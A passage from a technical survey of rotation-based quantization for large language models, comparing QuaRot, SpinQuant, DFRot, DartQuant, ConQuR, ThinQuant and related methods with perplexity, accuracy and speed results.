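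At 8 bits, QuaRot with RTN uses no calibration data and performs almost as well as the original model. At 6 bits, the 7B model's perplexity rose only to 5.56. At 4 bits, average accuracy on six question sets fell from 69.8% to 65.6% for the 7B model, from 72.6% to 69.8% for the 13B model and from 77.1% to 76.0% for the 70B model. The abstract's claim that QuaRot keeps 99% of the original accuracy applies to the 70B model; the 7B model keeps 94%.

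Llama 3 models degraded far more. Perplexity rose from 6.14 to 8.16 for the 8B model and from 2.86 to 6.66 for the 70B model, whose average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.2%. Liu and colleagues got a perplexity of 20.2 when they ran QuaRot on the 70B model. Both groups used GPTQ for the weights, but the random rotations and other settings may have differed.

Ashkboos and colleagues also quantized the parts of LLaMA-2 7B separately. Perplexity was 5.51 with only the cache at 4 bits, 5.60 with only the weights at 4 bits, and 5.94 with only the inputs of the weight matrices at 4 bits and no clipping. These input activations remain the hardest part to round, even after rotation.

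The cache tolerates fewer bits than the activations do, and its keys are more sensitive to quantization than its values. Perplexity was 5.68 with the whole cache at 3 bits. It was 5.75 with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, but 8.06 with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values.

The type of random rotation also affected perplexity. When Ashkboos and colleagues replaced the fused Hadamard rotations with random orthogonal ones, perplexity rose from 6.10 to 7.45 for the 7B model and from 3.79 to 4.07 for the 70B model.

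### How much of the damage is inside the blocks

If fused rotations were enough, one could skip the online ones and run the rotated model in unmodified software. Liu and colleagues tested this with SpinQuant, which learns R1 and R2 and uses plain Hadamard matrices for R3 and R4. Their WikiText-2 perplexities at W4A4KV16 were:

| Model | Original | R1 and R2 only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.5 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
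| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.1 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 13.4 | 5.7 |

For LLaMA-2 7B, the online rotations remove about 90% of the increase in perplexity that remains after the fused rotations. R3 is meant to protect the cache, which is at 16 bits in this test, so nearly all the benefit must come from R4. The input of the down-projection evidently has severe outliers that rotating the residual stream does not reduce.

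Random rotations produce a similar gap, so learning the rotations doesn't explain it. With random Hadamard matrices, Llama 3 8B answered 49.5% of common-sense questions correctly using only R1 and R2, and 64.2% using all four rotations. The original model scored 69.6%.

At 8 bits the activations are much easier to round. LLaMA-2 7B at W4A8KV16 had a perplexity of 5.8 with fused rotations alone and 5.7 with all four. Someone who needs only 8-bit activations can therefore leave out the online rotations with little increase in perplexity.

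### Speed and memory

Ashkboos and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, using a single layer because the whole model did not fit at large batch sizes. With QuaRot, a layer of LLaMA-2 7B processed 2,048-token prompts 1.97 to 2.16 times as fast as at 16 bits, and a layer of the 70B model processed them 3.16 to 3.33 times as fast. The speedup grew with batch size. Peak memory during generation fell by a factor of 3.60 to 3.75 for the 7B layer and about 3.9 for the 70B layer.

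These factors do not carry over directly to generating text. For a single sequence with the head sizes of LLaMA-2 7B, attention over 2,047 cached tokens took 1.16 milliseconds with the 4-bit cache and rotation, compared with 0.71 with the 16-bit cache. With 32 sequences at once, the 4-bit cache was faster, at 1.25 milliseconds compared with 2.10. The time saved by reading a smaller cache from memory exceeds the time added by quantization only when there is a lot of cached data to read.

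The online rotations added about 7% to the time of the 4-bit down-projection in LLaMA-2 7B and about 1% in the 70B model. The overhead reached 19% for some of the smaller square matrices. Liu and colleagues timed the whole Llama 3 8B model at W4A8 on a laptop processor, an Apple M1 Pro. Each token took 59 milliseconds with only fused rotations and 64 when online rotations were added, compared with 177 for the 16-bit model.

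The number of additions is a poor guide to these timings. Each round of the fast transform uses results from the previous round, so the GPU's parallel threads must also spend time repeatedly exchanging data. Agarwal and colleagues combine four rounds into one multiplication by a 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix, which the GPU's matrix units perform directly. A transform of 4,096 coordinates then takes three steps instead of 12. This at least doubles the number of arithmetic operations, but the matrix units are about eight times as fast as the GPU's ordinary units. The new version was typically 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as the standard version on an A100 GPU and 1.0 to 1.3 times as fast on an H100.

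They also checked accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit floating-point attention. The 16-bit model scored 65.38%. With 8-bit attention, the model scored 64.40% without rotation, 65.45% with the standard implementation of rotation, and 65.09% with the new one. Both implementations compute the same transform, so the 0.36-point difference between them is probably numerical noise. Rotation improved the score by at most about one point here, so that difference is a sizeable fraction of the benefit.

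### Formats with a scale for each small block

QuaRot uses integers with one step size for a token's entire vector, but newer chips also support 4-bit floating-point formats with a scale for each small block. MXFP4, an open standard that Nvidia and AMD support, has blocks of 32 entries, and each block's scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and finer scales. In both formats, each entry is its block's scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign.

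Quantizing in small blocks already provides part of the benefit of a rotation. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports a perplexity of 5.94 for LLaMA-2 7B using round-to-nearest (RTN) with 4-bit integers in blocks of 32 and no rotation. QuaRot with RTN had a perplexity of 8.37. QuaRot also rounds the cache, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. Combining the two methods can still help, since using groups of 64 entries in QuaRot with GPTQ lowered its perplexity from 6.10 to 5.88.

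But rotating across the full width of a vector can also increase quantization error. Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 64 and the other 4,095 are about 1 in size. Without rotation, 127 of the 128 MXFP4 blocks contain only small values and have fine grids. A Hadamard rotation of all 4,096 entries spreads the outlier across the vector, adding 1 or −1 to every coordinate, so typical values in every block grow from 1 to about 1.4. A rotation within each block of 32 instead adds about 11 in size to the entries in the outlier's own block and leaves the other 127 blocks without any contribution from the outlier.

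*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* tested full-width random Hadamard rotations in simulated MXFP4 at W4A4. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity.

| Model | RTN | RTN, rotated | GPTQ | GPTQ, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7.08 | 13.09 | 6.56 | 6.29 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5.90 | 7.03 | 5.41 | 5.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.23 | 9.56 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.91 | 17.86 | 13.35 | 12.78 |
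| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.27 | 13.36 | 9.50 | 9.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.56 | 6.65 | 6.00 | 5.73 |

With round-to-nearest, rotation hurt all six models. With GPTQ, it helped three, hurt two and made no difference to Llama 3 8B. Rotation makes 4-bit integers usable, but it does not reliably help in this format.

The paper attributes the damage partly to the power-of-two scales. If the largest value in a block is 7.9, the usual rule sets the scale to 1, and the value becomes 6, the largest number available. A finer scale, as in NVFP4, could represent it to within a few percent. Large values in a block therefore have large errors in MXFP4, and a full-width rotation makes the values in ordinary blocks larger. In a sample of activations from Llama 3 8B, rotation removed nearly all values above 3, which had been about 1% of the total, but raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%.

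This explanation seems incomplete. Full-width and block rotations both preserve the vector's squared length, so if the squared error in each block were a fixed fraction of the block's squared length, both would give the same total error. The difference must come from something else, such as how that fraction varies between blocks or how much later computations depend on each coordinate. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* also lists the gap between full-width and block rotations in MXFP4 as unexplained.

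A block rotation has small Hadamard matrices along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is still orthogonal, so it can replace R1 and be fused into the weights in the same way. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* reports substantial gains from this change. *DuQuant++* (2026) also uses rotations of size 32 but builds them around the outliers instead of drawing them at random.

The best rotation size may be larger than one block. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) combined Hadamard rotations with a variant of GPTQ and found that in MXFP4, rotations of size 128 clearly beat those of size 32, the block size. Results in this format were far worse without rotation. In NVFP4, the best size was 16, the same as the block, and the gain was much smaller. The best versions recovered 92.3% of the original accuracy in MXFP4 and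 96.6% in NVFP4. Since a rotation can evidently span several MXFP4 blocks without doing harm, mixing blocks can't by itself explain the trouble with full-width rotations.

Rotation also had opposite effects on the two formats in *FLAMIA* (2026), which rotates queries and keys across a head's 128 coordinates. For keys with outlier channels, rotation raised the cosine similarity between the attention output and the exact output, where 1 is a perfect match, from 0.749 to 0.816 in MXFP4 but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4. NVFP4's blocks of 16, each with a fine scale, already isolate an outlier well, and rotation spreads it into all eight blocks of the head. But when training included the same rotation, its effect was within the variation between runs in both formats.

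Training may also need a different kind of rotation. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) uses fixed Hadamard matrices of size 16 without random signs, because random signs sometimes made training less stable. Leaving them out gives less protection against the outliers that a fixed Hadamard matrix can create.

### Keeping the largest values out of the rotation

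A random rotation preserves a vector's length, including the contribution from outliers, and the rounding error after the rotation is proportional to that length squared. Storing the largest values separately and rotating only the rest can therefore reduce the error. *TORQUE* (Ben Basat, Mitzenmacher and Vargaftik, 2026) chooses how many values to store separately for each vector under a fixed budget of bits.

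Their method stores the k largest entries at 16 bits, replaces them by zeros and rotates what remains. It then stores any rotated value above a threshold c at 16 bits as well and rounds the others with s bits each. The squared error relative to the vector's squared length is at most

ρₖ · ε(c, s)

where ρₖ is the fraction of the squared length that remains after removing the k entries, and ε(c, s) is the relative error of rounding a rotated vector. If one entry holds 90% of the squared length, storing it separately cuts this bound to a tenth, for the same c and s. Each stored value costs 24 bits, including 8 for its position. Four of them in a group of 256 entries use up about 0.4 bits per entry, which are then unavailable for rounding the others. The method tries combinations of k, c and s and picks the one with the smallest predicted error.

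This reduced the squared error of TurboQuant, a rotation-based quantizer, by 34 to 51% at the same number of bits on activations from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The reductions were 20 to 45% for cached keys and 1 to 19% for cached values. Some of the largest were at fractional bit widths such as 2.5 bits, where TurboQuant has to mix precisions. Ben Basat and colleagues measured only reconstruction error, so the effect on perplexity is unknown.

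Storing values separately makes matrix multiplication inefficient, as it does in LLM.int8(), so the approach is better suited to stored data such as the key-value cache. Compressing a vector with both stages took 48 to 100% longer than with the underlying quantizers alone, but decompression took about the same time. This suits a cache because the model writes each entry once and reads it many times.

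### Use in software and released models

Ben Basat and colleagues point out that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, includes a cache quantizer that uses Hadamard rotation. Its companion tool for compressing models, LLM Compressor, can also apply rotations.

Released models use rotations less consistently. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* examined how developers had prepared their own 4-bit releases. Leading mixture-of-experts models from 2025 and 2026, which use only part of their weights for each token, had 4-bit weights without rotation. Their developers relied instead on small groups of weights with separate scales, higher precision for sensitive parts and, in some cases, training with quantization. Some other releases do use SpinQuant's rotations. Releases with 4-bit activations in NVFP4 don't mention a rotation, which is consistent with the small benefit experiments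 found from rotation in that format.

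## How rotations are learned

QuaRot's rotations are random and do not depend on the model. SpinQuant trains its rotations instead. Liu and colleagues freeze the pretrained weights W and solve

minimize L_Q(R1, R2 | W, X), with R1 and every R2 orthogonal

where L_Q is the next-token loss of the quantized model on calibration text X. Without rounding, computational invariance would make this loss the same for every choice of R1 and R2, so there would be nothing to learn. Any improvement has to come from smaller or less harmful rounding errors.

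### Gradient steps that stay orthogonal

Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from R, and the result is almost never orthogonal. Suppose R is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the step adds [0 −1; 1 0]. The sum, [1 −1; 1 1], stretches every vector by a factor of √2. Its transpose is no longer its inverse, so the model's output would change even before rounding. Smaller steps cause smaller errors, but the errors accumulate over many iterations.

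SpinQuant uses an update that multiplies R by another rotation instead of adding to it. The algorithm comes from Li, Li and Todorovic (2020), in *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform*. (The Stiefel manifold is the set of matrices with orthonormal columns; for square matrices, these are the orthogonal ones.) If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to R, one step consists of three formulas:

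1. Ĝ = GRᵀ − ½RRᵀGRᵀ
2. Y = Ĝᵀ − Ĝ
3. R′ = (I − (α/2)Y)⁻¹ (I + (α/2)Y) R

Since RRᵀ = I for a square rotation, the first formula reduces to Ĝ = ½GRᵀ. The second makes Y skew-symmetric (Yᵀ = −Y). Liu and colleagues print the second formula with the opposite sign, which would increase the loss if G is the gradient. In the original algorithm, Li and colleagues start from the negative gradient, which gives the sign above.

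Skew-symmetry matters because a small step from R to R + εYR keeps the matrix orthogonal to first order:

(R + εYR)(R + εYR)ᵀ = I + ε(Y + Yᵀ) + ε²YYᵀ

The middle term is zero, but the last one remains. The third formula, the Cayley transform, removes this error. With A = (α/2)Y, the factor in front of R is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and its transpose is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. These matrices commute, so the product of the factor and its transpose is exactly I. R′ is therefore orthogonal for any step size α.

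In the 2 × 2 example, αY is [0 −1; 1 0], and the Cayley transform gives [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6]. This matrix rotates vectors by about 53 degrees, and each of its columns has length 1.

Inverting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at every step would be slow. Multiplying both sides of the third formula by I − (α/2)Y gives

R′ = R + (α/2)Y(R + R′)

which has R′ on both sides. Li and colleagues start with the guess R + αYR, insert it on the right to get a better one, and repeat this once more. Each round needs only matrix multiplications. The result is approximate, so it is orthogonal only up to a small error. In the example, two rounds give columns of length 0.90 instead of 1, but the step there is very large. With a step a tenth of that size, the length is off by only about 0.001%. Liu and colleagues put the cost of an iteration at about twice that of ordinary gradient descent.

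### SpinQuant's settings

SpinQuant learns one R1 for the whole model and a separate R2 for each layer. R3 and R4 remain fixed Hadamard matrices because they are applied online and need a fast algorithm. In LLaMA-2 7B, R1 has 16.8 million entries and the 32 R2 matrices have 0.5 million in total. Together, this is about 0.26% of the number of weights in the model.

Training starts from random Hadamard matrices and runs for 100 iterations on 800 samples from WikiText-2. The learning rate begins at 1.5 and falls linearly to zero. More iterations did not lower perplexity, and 128 samples worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues report that training took 13 minutes for the 1B Llama 3 model, 30 minutes for the 8B model and 3.5 hours for LLaMA-2 70B.

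While the rotations are being learned, activations are quantized to 4 bits and weights stay at 16 bits. GPTQ quantizes the weights afterwards. This works better than quantizing both during learning because GPTQ can correct much of the weight error but none of the activation error, so the rotations should focus on reducing activation error. For LLaMA-2 7B at W4A4, Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.9 with this procedure and 6.7 when they learned the rotations with 4-bit weights as well.

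Rounding is a problem for any gradient method because its output is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. According to *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026), SpinQuant uses a straight-through estimator, a standard workaround that rounds normally in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients.

For a single reading matrix W, rounding turns the normalized input xR into xR + e, where e is the rounding error. Multiplying by RᵀW gives xW + eRᵀW, so the output is off by eRᵀW. The straight-through estimator treats e as a constant, so its gradient describes how a change in R would turn the existing error relative to the weights, but not how it would change the error's size. An implementation can recover some of this missing information by also differentiating the step size, which depends on the largest entry.

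*ReSpinQuant* (2026) reports that on Llama 3 8B, rotation matrices trained with the Cayley update stay very close to their Hadamard starting point. It uses this to give each layer its own rotation. The residual path then needs a d × d matrix to convert one layer's rotation to the next, and this matrix is close to the identity because training changes the rotations so little. ReSpinQuant therefore applies the conversion only within a subspace of r directions and leaves the other directions unchanged, which takes roughly 2dr multiplications per token instead of d².

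### Fitting the rotation to the calibration text

Any learned rotation can overfit the calibration text. Liu and colleagues found little difference when they replaced WikiText-2 with C4. In *DartQuant*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a third collection, the Penn Treebank of newspaper text, with rotations trained on the full network loss. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-2 13B.

| Calibration text | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank | C4 |
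|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.88 | 50.94 | 6.73 |
| WikiText-2 | 5.21 | 58.39 | 7.40 |
| Penn Treebank | 5.33 | 49.14 | 7.41 |
| C4 | 5.33 | 60.59 | 7.32 |

Liu and colleagues found that switching the calibration data between WikiText-2 and C4 makes little difference. But after calibration on Penn Treebank, the quantized model predicts that text better than the original does. Rotation cannot improve the model at full precision, so the gain must come from rounding errors that happen to improve predictions on this kind of text. R1 alone has 26 million adjustable entries, which evidently gives the optimizer enough freedom to find such errors.

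*OptRot* (2025) avoids the issue by using no text. It applies the same Cayley update to R1 and R2, but its objective comes from a bound on GPTQ's error that depends on the largest rotated weights. This objective targets weight errors, so it does not directly address activation outliers.

### Alternating between targets and rotations

Training on the full network loss requires forward and backward passes through the whole model. Several methods replace this loss with one that measures only how well the rotated activations suit rounding. *DFRot* minimizes the squared rounding error of the vectors that the blocks read:

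Σ w(x) · ‖xR1 − Q(xR1)‖²

Here Q rounds to 4 bits, and the sum runs over calibration tokens. The weight w(x) is 1 for ordinary tokens and γ² for tokens with massive activations, which are rare but have a large effect on accuracy.

DFRot alternates between two steps. It first rounds every rotated vector and stores the results as targets. Then it keeps these targets fixed and finds the rotation that brings the original vectors closest to them. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem that also appears in ProcrustesGPT. If the rows of X are the calibration vectors and the rows of T are their targets, with both multiplied by γ for massive-activation tokens, the solution is

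R1 = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀT

The new rotation changes the rounded values, so the two steps are repeated for a total of 100 iterations. No gradient passes through the rounding, and the solution is orthogonal by construction.

The method needs only one sequence of 2,048 tokens. In LLaMA-2 7B, this gives 131,072 vectors, one per token at the input to each of the 64 blocks. On one A100 GPU, the optimization takes 8 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion weights and less than 90 minutes for those with 70 billion.

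Values of γ between 50 and 200 worked well. With γ = 1, LLaMA-2 13B performed worse than with the starting rotation, and optimizing only the massive-activation tokens hurt three of the models. DFRot gave better final results when it started from random Hadamard matrices than from random orthogonal ones, which the paper attributes to local minima. SpinQuant is less sensitive to the starting matrix, and reached a perplexity of 6.2 from either type on LLaMA-2 7B at W4A4 with round-to-nearest weights.

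*ConQuR* (May 2026) uses the same alternation with simpler targets. It scales each activation vector to length 1 and defines the target as

z = sign(xR) / √d

so all entries of z have the same absolute size. Such points are the corners of a hypercube, and they have the smallest possible largest entry for a vector of length 1. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖xR − z‖² = 2 − (2/√d) · Σ|(xR)ⱼ|

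Moving the vectors closer to corners is therefore the same as increasing the sum of their absolute entries.

Suppose the calibration set contains (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). The nearest corner to both is (0.71, 0.71). The best compromise is a rotation of about 18 degrees, which gives (0.82, 0.57) and (0.57, 0.82). Neither vector reaches the corner, but the largest entry in the set falls from 0.96 to 0.82.

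ConQuR updates R1 and the rotations of the attention values as it processes 128 WikiText-2 sequences in small batches. For each Procrustes problem, it accumulates a single matrix, the product of targets and activations, so it does not store the activations. It can also round each layer's input during calibration, so that later layers receive the same kind of errors as in actual use. At W4A4KV4, calibrating with rounded inputs gave lower average perplexity than calibrating at full precision for three of five models, but higher for LLaMA-2 13B and Llama 3 70B.

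### Shaping the distribution of activations

Shao and colleagues began with the number of rotated entries above a threshold. This count is unsuitable for gradient descent because it changes only in jumps. Variance does not work either, since a rotation preserves a vector's length, and for entries that average zero the variance is just the squared length divided by d. Kurtosis does vary, but progress was slow because a Hadamard rotation had already brought the values close to a Gaussian distribution. They settled on what they call the Whip loss:

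Whip = Σ exp(−|xᵢ|)

This function is steepest near zero, so minimizing it pushes small entries away from zero. Because the vector's length is fixed, the large entries must shrink. For example, the loss is 1.14 for the vector (2, 0) and 0.49 for the rotated vector (1.41, 1.41).

For a single vector of fixed length, the Whip loss is smallest when all entries have the same absolute size, though Shao and colleagues describe the goal as a uniform distribution of values. Equal absolute sizes are also the ideal in ConQuR. One rotation cannot produce them for thousands of different vectors, so both methods compromise between tokens, but in different ways.

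DartQuant also replaces the Cayley update. It keeps an unconstrained matrix Z and uses QR decomposition to factor it into an orthogonal matrix R and an upper triangular matrix. The loss uses only R, but the optimizer updates Z, so any standard optimizer works. For an n × n matrix, the decomposition takes about (4/3)n³ operations, compared with about 6n³ of extra work for Cayley. The measured speedup was 1.4 times, less than these counts suggest.

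Most of DartQuant's savings come from leaving the network out of the optimization. Shao and colleagues report that for a 70B model, DartQuant needs 47 times fewer GPU-hours and 10 times less memory than earlier methods, and runs on a single RTX 3090 in about three hours. Makni and colleagues measured a smaller advantage, about ninefold, on newer H200 GPUs, where Llama 3 70B took 111 minutes with DartQuant and 16.7 GPU-hours with SpinQuant. DartQuant also stores a tenth of the token vectors from 128 sequences at every layer, which took about 960 GiB of disk space for this model.

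Rotations can also be calculated directly, without optimization. For two coordinates, this means finding the angle that makes both equally large, such as the 45-degree turn that takes (10, 0) to (7.07, 7.07). *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization* (2025) derives its rotation angles from the size and distribution of the outliers, arguing that straight-through gradients make rotation learning oscillate. Its method, SingleQuant, quantizes LLaMA-2 13B in 37 seconds, compared with 14 hours for an optimization-based baseline. That baseline is unusually slow, since Liu and colleagues report that learning SpinQuant's rotations on the same model takes 30 minutes.

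### ThinQuant: learning from a few hundred vectors

ThinQuant (September 2026) reduces both the amount of calibration data and the size of the matrix to optimize. Makni and colleagues start from the worst case, the largest entry of any calibration vector after rotation. They write vectors as columns, so the objective is

minimize over R: the largest absolute entry of any Rx

Each entry of Rx measures how far x extends along one row of R, so for any rotation, only the vectors that extend furthest in some direction can determine the maximum. These are the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors and their negatives.

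Finding all the corners would take too long in thousands of dimensions, so ThinQuant samples them. It draws 8,192 random directions, records which activation extends furthest along each, and keeps the activations that come first most often. For R1 it keeps 2L + 1 vectors, where L is the number of layers, or 161 for Llama 3 70B. Makni and colleagues prove that the expected error in the objective under a random rotation is at most

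(length of the longest vector) · √(3q)

where q is the probability that the furthest vector in a random direction is missing from the selection.

In Llama 3 8B, a single vector extended furthest in 88% of the random directions. It must be much longer than the others, because two vectors of equal length are equally likely to extend further in a random direction. The selection therefore probably favours tokens with massive activations, much as DFRot does by giving them extra weight. In Llama 3.1 405B, the top vector extended furthest in only 22% of directions.

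Having so few vectors also simplifies the optimization. With a single vector in three dimensions, the objective depends only on where the rotation sends that vector. Any further rotation around the new direction leaves the objective unchanged, so three numbers are enough to describe the relevant part of a 3 × 3 rotation.

In general, let the columns of U be the selected vectors, and let r be the number of dimensions they span. One can write U = Q_U S, where Q_U is a d × r matrix with orthonormal columns. Then

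RU = (RQ_U)S = VS

where V = RQ_U also has size d × r and orthonormal columns. The objective depends on R only through V, and any such V can be extended to a full rotation when r is less than d. Optimizing V is therefore exactly equivalent to optimizing R for the selected vectors. For Llama 3 70B, which has 8,192 coordinates, V has at most 1.3 million entries, compared with 67 million for R.

The largest entry is awkward to optimize because it depends on one coordinate at a time. ThinQuant instead subtracts each rotated vector's average and minimizes the sum of the fourth powers of the resulting entries. It can ignore the average because its rounding grid runs from the smallest to the largest entry, so shifting all entries equally does not widen the grid. The algorithm, called ADMM, splits the problem into simpler steps. One step solves a cubic equation for each entry, another computes a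 least-squares fit, and a third solves a Procrustes problem to make V orthonormal again.

ThinQuant then completes the rotation with random Hadamard directions, which make up about 98% of all directions in Llama 3 70B. This completion does not affect the selected vectors, but it can affect how well all the others are rounded.

Makni and colleagues compared the learned rotations at W4A4KV4, with GPTQ for the weights. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity.

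| Model | Original | SpinQuant | DartQuant | ThinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.47 | 6.12 | 6.33 | 6.18 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 4.88 | 5.35 | 5.51 | 5.47 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.32 | 3.85 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 7.67 | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 | 5.05 | 7.55 | 5.63 |

For Llama 3 70B, ThinQuant finished in just under 12 minutes and used 0.51 GiB of disk space. SpinQuant had the lowest perplexity for all five models, but it trains directly on next-token prediction, using text from the same source as the test. Its lead was less consistent on question sets, where ThinQuant had slightly higher average accuracy for LLaMA-2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

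The large gap between ThinQuant and DartQuant on Llama 3 70B is doubtful. *ConQuR* lists an average perplexity of 8.46 for DartQuant on this model over WikiText-2, Penn Treebank and C4, so the three values add up to about 25.4. In the runs by Makni and colleagues, WikiText-2 and C4 alone add up to 23.2. That would leave about 2 for Penn Treebank, on which even the unquantized model has a perplexity of about 8.5. DartQuant evidently performed much better in the *ConQuR* experiments, where it also ranks ahead of SpinQuant on this model, the reverse of the order in the table.

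ThinQuant's efficiency matters most for very large models. It calibrated the rotations for Llama 3.1 405B in 2 hours and 7 minutes on a single H200 GPU. The original model had a perplexity of 1.44. At W4A4 with GPTQ, perplexity was 3.10 with the learned rotations and 5.82 with random ones. With GPTQ's successor, GPTAQ, it was 2.97 and 3.48. Switching to the better rounding method while keeping random rotations therefore recovered much of what learning the rotations gained.

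The next table compares the main methods. The times for SpinQuant, DartQuant and ThinQuant are from Makni and colleagues, who used H200 GPUs, while DFRot's time is for an A100.

| Method | Learns | Objective | Calibration data | Time for Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpinQuant | R1, R2 | Next-token loss with rounded activations | 800 WikiText-2 samples | 16.7 GPU-hours |
| DFRot | R1 | Squared rounding error, with extra weight on massive activations | One sequence of 2,048 tokens | Under 90 minutes |
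| DartQuant | R1, R2 | Whip loss on rotated activations | A tenth of the tokens in 128 sequences | 111 minutes |
| ConQuR | R1, R2 | Distance to the nearest hypercube corner | 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens | – |
| ThinQuant | R1, R2 | Fourth powers of centred entries | 161 selected vectors for R1, one per head for each R2 | 12 minutes |

### Scaling and general invertible maps

Unlike a rotation, scaling can shift large values from the activations to the weights, as in SmoothQuant. OSTQuant learns scaling factors together with the rotations and trains both end to end to keep the quantized model's predictions close to the original's. FlatQuant learns general invertible matrices, which include rotations and scalings as special cases.

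*DFRot* quotes OSTQuant's published results at W4A4KV4. On Llama 3 8B, OSTQuant and SpinQuant had nearly the same perplexity, 7.29 and 7.35. On Llama 3 70B, OSTQuant's was 4.01 and SpinQuant's was 6.24. SpinQuant did better on the 70B model elsewhere, with 5.5 in its original paper and 5.05 in runs by Makni and colleagues, so the advantage of OSTQuant's scaling there is probably closer to one point than two.

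The extra freedom is harder to fuse into the model because scaling changes lengths. Without its constant factor, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). Halving the first coordinate beforehand gives (1.5, 4), which has length 4.27 and normalizes to (0.35, 0.94). Doubling the first coordinate again then yields (0.70, 0.94) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Both entries are too large by a factor of 1.17. This factor depends on the token's vector, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

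Coordinates can still be scaled after RMSNorm divides the vector by its length. RMSNorm already multiplies each coordinate by a gain at that point, so new gains can include the scaling factors and the matrices that read the result can undo them without extra computation. Per-coordinate gains can't represent a general invertible matrix, so the model would have to apply it during inference.

Another option is to let the transformation change the unrounded model. *Activation Denoising* (Scholten, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight matrix by a linear filter that makes its output less sensitive to errors from earlier layers. The filter doesn't need to be orthogonal or invertible because nothing elsewhere in the model undoes it, and it adds no work during inference. Rotations make each layer easier to round, while the filter limits how far the remaining errors spread, which is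 probably why the filter improved weight quantization with both random and learned rotations.

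## Why learned rotations usually beat random ones

Learning a rotation is worth the effort only if some rotations work better than others. Liu and colleagues tested 100 random orthogonal rotations on LLaMA-2 7B, quantizing the model to W4A4 with each. Average accuracy on common-sense questions differed by 13 percentage points between the best and worst rotations. With 100 random Hadamard rotations, the difference was 6 points. A learned rotation did better than the best random rotation of either kind, and its accuracy varied very little with the random seed.

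The best and worst of 100 draws are extremes. A second experiment on the same model, with round-to-nearest weights, gives averages and the variation between runs:

| Rotation | Accuracy, W4A16 | Accuracy, W4A4 | Perplexity, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal | 62.5 ± 0.8 | 49.4 ± 2.8 | 15.9 ± 4.0 |
| Random Hadamard | 62.4 ± 1.0 | 59.0 ± 1.0 | 8.2 ± 0.7 |
| Learned | 64.6 ± 0.3 | 61.8 ± 0.4 | 6.2 ± 0.03 |

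The original model scores 66.9%. The two kinds of random rotation perform equally well when only the weights are quantized to 4 bits. When the activations are also quantized to 4 bits, Hadamard rotations score almost ten points higher, so their advantage must come from their effect on activations.

### Why Hadamard rotations beat other random ones

*DFRot* traces the difference to tokens with massive activations, which are often fewer than one in a thousand. The paper quantized four Llama models with each kind of rotation, then repeated the test with those tokens' activations kept at 16 bits. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for three of the models at W4A4KV4, with GPTQ for the weights.

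| Model | Orthogonal | Hadamard | Orthogonal, massive tokens at 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

Random orthogonal and Hadamard rotations perform equally well when tokens with massive activations are kept at 16 bits, which suggests that any difference between them comes from these tokens. The rounding errors fit this explanation. For most tokens, both rotations reduce the error by about the same amount. For tokens with massive activations, random orthogonal rotations make the error much larger than with no rotation, while Hadamard rotations make it slightly smaller. With 8-bit activations, the choice of rotation makes no difference, and Llama 3 8B has a perplexity of 6.52 with either.

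After normalization, every token's vector in a model with 4,096 coordinates has length 64. If a massive activation makes up the whole vector, the vector is (64, 0, …, 0), which rounds without error because the largest value and zero are both on the grid. A Hadamard rotation turns it into 4,096 entries of 1 or −1. The 4-bit step is then 1/7, so each entry is exactly seven steps from zero and the error is still zero.

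A random orthogonal rotation turns the same vector into one whose entries look like Gaussian samples with a typical size of 1. The largest of 4,096 such entries is usually about 3.8, so the step is 3.8/7, or 0.54. The mean squared rounding error is about the step squared divided by 12, or 0.025 per entry, which is 2.5% of the vector's squared length. This is the same error that a random rotation gives any other vector, even though this vector could be quantized accurately without one.

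Real tokens are less extreme. In LLaMA-2 7B, two coordinates have massive activations. After a Hadamard rotation, two large entries a and b contribute (a + b)/64 or (a − b)/64 to each coordinate, up to sign. The largest entry is then at most √2 times the typical one, and the squared error should be roughly a seventh of what a random orthogonal rotation causes, or less.

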